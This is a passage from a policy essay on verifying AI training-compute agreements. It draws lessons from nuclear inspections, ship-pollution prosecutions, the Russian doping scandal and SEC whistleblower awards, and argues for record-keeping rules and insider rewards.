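*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) traces the Additional Protocol to the 1991 discovery that inspectors had missed a large Iraqi nuclear programme. The IAEA can also request special inspections, but a country can block them. In 1993 it requested one at two sites in North Korea, after satellite images and its own samples suggested that the country had hidden plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

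An AI treaty of the kind described earlier could copy this sequence of tip, question, visit and referral. But the IAEA can check a tip against a state's declared stocks of nuclear material, which inspectors have measured over many years, and no verifier has a similar record of the world's AI chips.

### What is left after enrichment and after training

Enriching uranium releases tiny particles that settle on floors, walls and equipment. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the proportions of uranium isotopes in single particles. Even years after the work ended, this can show that someone enriched uranium and to what level. In 2008 inspectors visited a site in Syria where Israel had bombed a suspected reactor the year before. Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building, but samples still contained particles of processed uranium.

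Some of the particles that inspectors found in Iran contained highly enriched uranium, which suggested that Iran had made material close to weapons grade. The IAEA later concluded that most of this uranium had probably arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. Particles also provide little information about how many kilograms a plant produced.

A training run leaves less behind.

| | Uranium enrichment | AI training |
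|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Centrifuges, which have few other uses | Chips, which can go straight back to serving customers |
| Product | Uranium that someone has to store and guard | A model file that anyone with access can copy |
| Residue | Particles that can survive a renovation | No physical residue that identifies the run |
| Evidence of quantity | Measured stocks and plant records | Job logs, power data and bills |

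A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single drive. Its owner can hide or delete it in minutes. A verifier who obtains the file may find clues in it, like those that linked DeepSeek's V4 to Blackwell chips, but can rarely tell from the file alone how much compute was used to train the model.

Inspectors looking for undisclosed AI training can't wait as long as nuclear inspectors can. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed a dispute over access to a suspect site to last up to 24 days. Its supporters argued that Iran could not remove every trace of uranium in that time. In the same time, an AI company could move its chips, return them to ordinary work and edit its logs. An insider who had kept a copy of the original logs would be much more important than Iran's exile critics were in the case of Natanz, because inspectors might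 find no other evidence.

A genuine job log shows the scale of the work, which a swab for particles does not. But a log's contents, unlike a particle's composition, depend on the honesty of the company, which can falsify them.

The nuclear comparison also works better for some violations than for others. A secret data centre is fairly similar to Natanz, since an insider can give its location and inspectors can go and look. An undeclared run in a known data centre is closer to the Soviet biological programme, where visitors could see the equipment but had to rely on people to learn what it was for. Allison and Herzog describe a similar division within nuclear programmes. Making the material usually requires large plants or releases detectable emissions, but a state can assemble the weapon in a small laboratory, so inspectors concentrate on the material. The equivalent for AI would be to concentrate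 on chips.

Inspectors who find undeclared enrichment early may still have time to act, because a state needs months or years to accumulate enough uranium for a weapon and then has to build the weapon. A 90-day training run leaves much less time, and Daley says detecting one after someone has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". His example treaty between the United States and China would require laboratories and cloud providers to keep tamper-evident records. A tip about a finished run could help investigators search those records.

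## What ship pollution, doping and securities enforcement show

Investigators who get a tip about a finished training run have to turn to the company's records, because little other evidence remains. Coast guards have the same problem with oily waste that crews pump overboard at night, which has usually dispersed long before the ship reaches port. Most of their cases therefore depend on a logbook and on crew members who know it is false. Anti-doping and securities investigators also rely heavily on insiders who can show that official records are wrong.

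### Bypass pipes and false logbooks

Oily water collects at the bottom of a ship's engine room. Under MARPOL, the main international convention on pollution from ships, the crew may discharge this water only after a separator has cut its oil content to 15 parts per million, and they must enter every discharge in an oil record book. Treating the waste takes time and ports charge to take it, so some engineers fit a "magic pipe" that carries it around the separator and into the sea. They leave the discharge out of the book or record it as treated water.

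The U.S. Congress' *Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships* (2021 text) applies the convention's oil rules to foreign ships only while they are in US waters. If a foreign crew dumps oil in mid-ocean, prosecutors therefore usually charge the owner over the false record book that the ship brought into an American port. They have to show that the book is false, but they don't have to find the oil. The U.S. Code's *Penalties for violations* (2018) lets the court pay up to half of the fine to "the person giving information leading to conviction".

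The usual evidence is photographs. In Baltimore in February 2011, an engineer gave Coast Guard investigators a phone with 300 pictures of a magic pipe pumping out sludge and oily waste, according to the Center for Public Integrity. If a dated picture shows such a pipe in use on a day when the record book lists no discharge, the book is probably false. Inspectors can then open the pipe to look for oil and compare the book with the crew's measurements of waste tank levels.

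A cruise ship case shows that an insider's report can lead to a penalty even after the crew removes the pipe. In 2013 a newly hired engineer on the *Caribbean Princess* told British authorities that colleagues had used a magic pipe off the coast of England, and he left the ship at Southampton. According to US prosecutors, senior engineers then removed the pipe and told the crew to lie. Britain gave the US Coast Guard photographs of the pipe and of the same spot after its removal. In 2017 a court sentenced Princess Cruise Lines to pay $40 million for dumping waste and falsifying logbooks, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *What is the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships?* The law firm Mahany Ertl says the crewman who reported the company received $1 million, or 2.5% of the penalty.

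Other crews have received a larger share. In 2007 the shipping company Overseas Shipholding Group paid $37 million, and a dozen crew members got $437,500 each, together about 14% of the total. One had kept a journal hidden inside another book. Collings's *Memorandum and Order on Motion for Approval of Attorneys Fees* records that the twelve worked on several of the company's ships, so they could describe more than one ship's practices. In a smaller case, a court fined the German company Reederei Karl Schlüter and one individual a total of $1,005,000 over a false record book and divided $502,000 among four crew members.

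The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for whistleblowers, examined the court records of 100 prosecutions under the act between 1993 and 2017. It found that whistleblowers were responsible for 76% of the successful cases. Courts awarded 205 of them about $33 million, an average of roughly $160,000 each. An anti-pollution group cited by Mahany Ertl claims only that tips are behind over half of successful cases.

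Either figure would make crew members the main source of these prosecutions, but neither shows how often crews dump oil without anyone reporting it. The 76% also can't show how much the rewards mattered, because courts could pay them throughout the period. A large reward could also tempt an engineer to keep taking pictures while the dumping continues.

An AI company's false compute declaration is similar to a false oil record book, and a job log could serve as evidence of it, as the photographs did for the ships. But a ship has to enter port to do business, and the Coast Guard can board it there. An AI company can train a model on one continent and sell access to it on another without moving any chips. A regulator could copy part of the ship law by making an accurate compute declaration a condition of selling a model in its market. It could then punish a false declaration even if the training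 took place abroad.

### Two copies of the Moscow laboratory's database

The Russian government was involved in the country's doping scheme and controlled the evidence of it. Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, began writing to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) about the scheme in 2010. WADA had little power to conduct its own investigations at the time, and its staff eventually put him in touch with the German journalist Hajo Seppelt. Stepanov's wife Yuliya, an 800-metre runner who had doped, secretly recorded athletes and coaches. The German broadcaster ARD showed the recordings in December 2014.

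WADA appointed a commission, which largely confirmed the Stepanovs' account in November 2015. It also found that the director of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, Grigory Rodchenkov, had ordered 1,417 samples destroyed shortly before WADA inspectors arrived. Rodchenkov moved to the United States and told The New York Times in May 2016 that he had helped swap athletes' tainted urine for clean urine through a hole in a wall at the 2014 Sochi Winter Olympics. Investigators later found scratches inside the caps of the supposedly tamper-proof bottles, and some samples contained more salt than a human body could produce.

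More testing would not have exposed the doping, because the laboratory that ran the tests was falsifying them. A verifier that relies on job logs supplied by an AI company has a similar problem, because the company could falsify the logs.

The insiders' testimony was enough to expose the scheme but often not enough to punish individual athletes. By September 2017, sports authorities had closed 95 of the first 96 cases against athletes for lack of evidence, partly because Russia had not handed over the laboratory's data.

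That October an unnamed whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the laboratory's database, which covered tests from 2012 to 2015, and WADA announced this in November. In 2018 WADA made access to the laboratory's own data a condition of lifting sanctions on Russia's anti-doping agency, and its team copied the data in Moscow in January 2019.

WADA's investigators compared the two copies test by test and found that hundreds of suspicious results in the whistleblower's copy were missing from the official one, along with related files. The alterations affected 145 of the 298 athletes whom WADA considered most suspicious. Someone had also planted fake messages suggesting that Rodchenkov had extorted money from athletes.

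The mismatch alone didn't show which copy was false, and Russia blamed Rodchenkov and his associates for the differences. But forensic experts found traces of deletions in the official copy, some made in December 2018 and January 2019, and signs that someone had backdated computers to make the data look unchanged since 2015. Rodchenkov had left Russia three years before those deletions. Somebody altered the data even though the Russian side knew that WADA had an earlier copy.

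In December 2020, ten years after Stepanov first wrote to WADA, the Court of Arbitration for Sport agreed that Russia's anti-doping agency had broken the rules, but it cut WADA's four-year sanctions to two years.

An investigator could compare compute logs in the same way. Suppose a cluster manager copies a job log in June, and it shows one job on 40,000 chips for 120 days. In September the regulator obtains the company's official log, which says the same chips were serving customers. The investigator could look for these signs of tampering:

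- The official log skips a job number, or many job numbers differ from those in the leaked copy.
- The dates inside the log don't match the dates on which the computer last changed the file.
- Storage systems or repair records still refer to the missing job. A company has to find and edit all of these to hide it.

The manager could also have forged the leaked copy. One protection is to calculate a short code from the file in June and leave the code with a lawyer. If the file still produces that code in September, the manager has not since edited it to contradict the official log. The code can't show that the file was genuine in June.

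The Moscow case also shows that a comparison may reveal tampering without showing what the missing records contained. The deletion of test data made it clear that somebody had tampered with the database, but made it harder to establish what some athletes had taken. If a company deleted a job's records, the regulator might similarly prove the deletion without learning how many FLOP the job used. A law that made deletion itself a serious offence would help in such a case.

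### The SEC's tips and awards

The SEC's reward programme, the best known, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected in a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The table combines figures from the SEC, Beri and Baker, the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) and Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Tips | People who received awards | Total awards | Enforcement actions |
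|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 24,980 | 47 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | 48 | about $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | 65 | about $158 million | 348 |

For the year to 30 September 2026, the SEC (2026) reported court and agency orders totalling $1.095 billion. Civil penalties made up $343 million, and the rest was illegal profits and interest that wrongdoers had to give up. Enforcement actions have fallen by 56% since 2023, while the number of tips has risen. If both trends continue, a tip will become less likely to lead to a case, and therefore to an award.

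For 2024, 47 awards and 24,980 tips give a ratio of 0.19%. This doesn't show that the other 99.8% of tips were false. More than 14,000 of the tips came from two people, according to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*. Without those two people's tips, the ratio would be about 0.43%.

Most people who received awards in 2024 had sent their tips in earlier years, because the SEC pays only after it has won a case, which can take years. Many true tips never qualify for an award. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) says the agency denied awards to 275 people that fiscal year, and lists the usual reasons for denial. For example, SEC staff may not have used the information, or they may have asked the person about the matter before the tip arrived. An accurate report of a $500,000 fraud would normally earn nothing either.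 One person whose help had saved investigators considerable time was not paid because the SEC had collected no money in the case.

A compute regulator could estimate what share of tips are correct by choosing 100 at random each year and investigating all of them fully. If eight proved correct, the share among all tips would probably be between 4% and 15%. That estimate would be a much better basis for setting likelihood ratios than the number of awards.

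Mass submissions could be a problem for such a regulator too. The same two people sent the SEC about 12,000 tips in 2025. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC's whistleblower office has only 30 to 50 staff. That would have meant 540 to 900 tips per staff member in 2025. Jarvis (2026) reports in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* that whistleblowers' lawyers see AI causing a surge of tips. The SEC's total fell slightly in 2026, but tips from other people could still have surged if the two mass senders sent fewer.

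Three SEC whistleblower cases from 2025 show how the agency uses insiders. One whistleblower received an award of about $2 million for information that led the agency to open an investigation. A group shared an award of about $12 million for helping to widen an existing one. A third whistleblower, who was unpaid, explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and documents, and helped staff draft subpoenas. This insider mainly helped by telling the SEC what to demand, which was useful because companies must normally comply.

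### How much fraud employees reveal

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that employees or outsiders revealed, employees accounted for 17%, more than the media (13%), auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%), though no single group accounted for a majority.

These percentages cover only frauds that came to light. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, published more than a decade later, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated how many stayed hidden. They used the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whose former clients had to find new auditors and faced much closer scrutiny from regulators and the press. This made any existing fraud more likely to come out.

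Suppose, using invented percentages, that this scrutiny exposed fraud at 12% of Andersen's former clients, while normal scrutiny exposed it at 4% of other companies. If the two groups committed fraud equally often, normal scrutiny caught at most a third of it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales also found that normal scrutiny catches a third of fraud. They estimate that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in any year, with a range of 7% to 14%.

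The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. It understates normal detection if they were more dishonest, and overstates it if the extra scrutiny also missed some frauds.

Together, the two papers suggest that employees revealed about 6% of all frauds (17% of a third). This estimate is rough because the papers don't define fraud in exactly the same way. If it is about right, the absence of employee disclosures would lower the probability that a company was committing fraud only from 10% to about 9.5%. Both papers use data from before the SEC's reward programme began in 2011, so employees may reveal more today.

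### Whether rewards bring people forward

The 2010 paper also offers some of the best evidence on rewards. Healthcare employees can more often seek rewards under the False Claims Act, because healthcare companies often bill the government. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Rewards are a plausible reason for the difference, though ordinary staff may also find false billing easier to recognise than false accounts.

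In experiments, too, rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, according to a literature review cited by Beri and Baker. The review found conflicting evidence on whether money weakens people's moral reasons for reporting. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how many succeed, because companies would gain little by obeying the rules if false reports often led to fines.

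One recommendation is to pay AI whistleblowers a percentage of the fine, perhaps more than the SEC's 10–30%, but always less than the whole fine. Otherwise an employee and a company could arrange a violation and share the profit.

How large a reward needs to be depends on who has the evidence. If California paid whistleblowers 30% of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, the $300,000 might persuade a data-centre technician to speak, but would be unlikely to persuade a researcher with $2 million in company shares to lose. California doesn't pay such a reward. A share of a much larger fine might persuade both. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be €600 million and a 10% share of it €60 million, but the EU AI Act provides for no rewards.

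Payment also affects how a source behaves before reporting. The SEC reduced eight awards in 2025 because the whistleblowers had delayed unreasonably, and four because they had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. An AI programme would need a similar rule about delay, because an entire training run could start and finish within three months.

### What made these disclosures usable

Insiders' evidence was useful in these fields partly because the law or the sport's rules required organisations to keep records, which the evidence could contradict. Insiders could carry their evidence out on a phone or a drive, and an authority could then obtain more. Ship and securities whistleblowers could also receive part of a fine. Anti-doping rules let athletes who inform on others receive shorter bans, but the doping whistleblowers had no fund to pay them, so financial rewards are helpful but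 not essential.

AI rules have some of these features.

| | Records that must exist | What an insider can carry | How an authority gets more | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship pollution | Oil record book | Photographs of a bypass pipe | Boards the ship in a US port | Up to half the fine |
| Russian doping | Laboratory test data | Recordings, a database copy | Makes access a condition of lifting sanctions | None from fines |
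| US securities | Company accounts | Emails, ledgers | Issues subpoenas | 10–30% of money collected |
| EU AI Act | Training compute in technical documentation | Job logs, cloud bills | Demands documentation | None |
| California's SB 53 | No compute record | Job logs, cloud bills | Investigates suspected violations of the act | None |
| US chip export controls | Sales and shipping records | Invoices, serial numbers | Demands exporters' records | Only if Congress passes the pending bill |

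The EU comes closest for training compute. If an engineer in Paris had a log showing 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the provider's documentation gave 9 × 10²⁵, the AI Office would have a specific document to test and could fine the provider for supplying a false one. The main gap is that the documentation duty covers only models a company puts on the EU market. Under SB 53, a colleague in California would have no official compute figure to contradict. Export records could help detect smuggled chips, but they don't show what anyone trained on those chips.

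Even in the EU, the required documentation gives a total and the method behind it, so a company could delete the logs used to calculate it. The Moscow comparison worked because investigators could examine individual test results. Regulators could allow a similar comparison by requiring developers to keep job logs, power readings and chip inventories for several years. These files would be small compared with the models, and an honest company would need much of this information to run its clusters anyway. The logs would also let a company clear itself if a source mistook its whole research budget for that of a single run.
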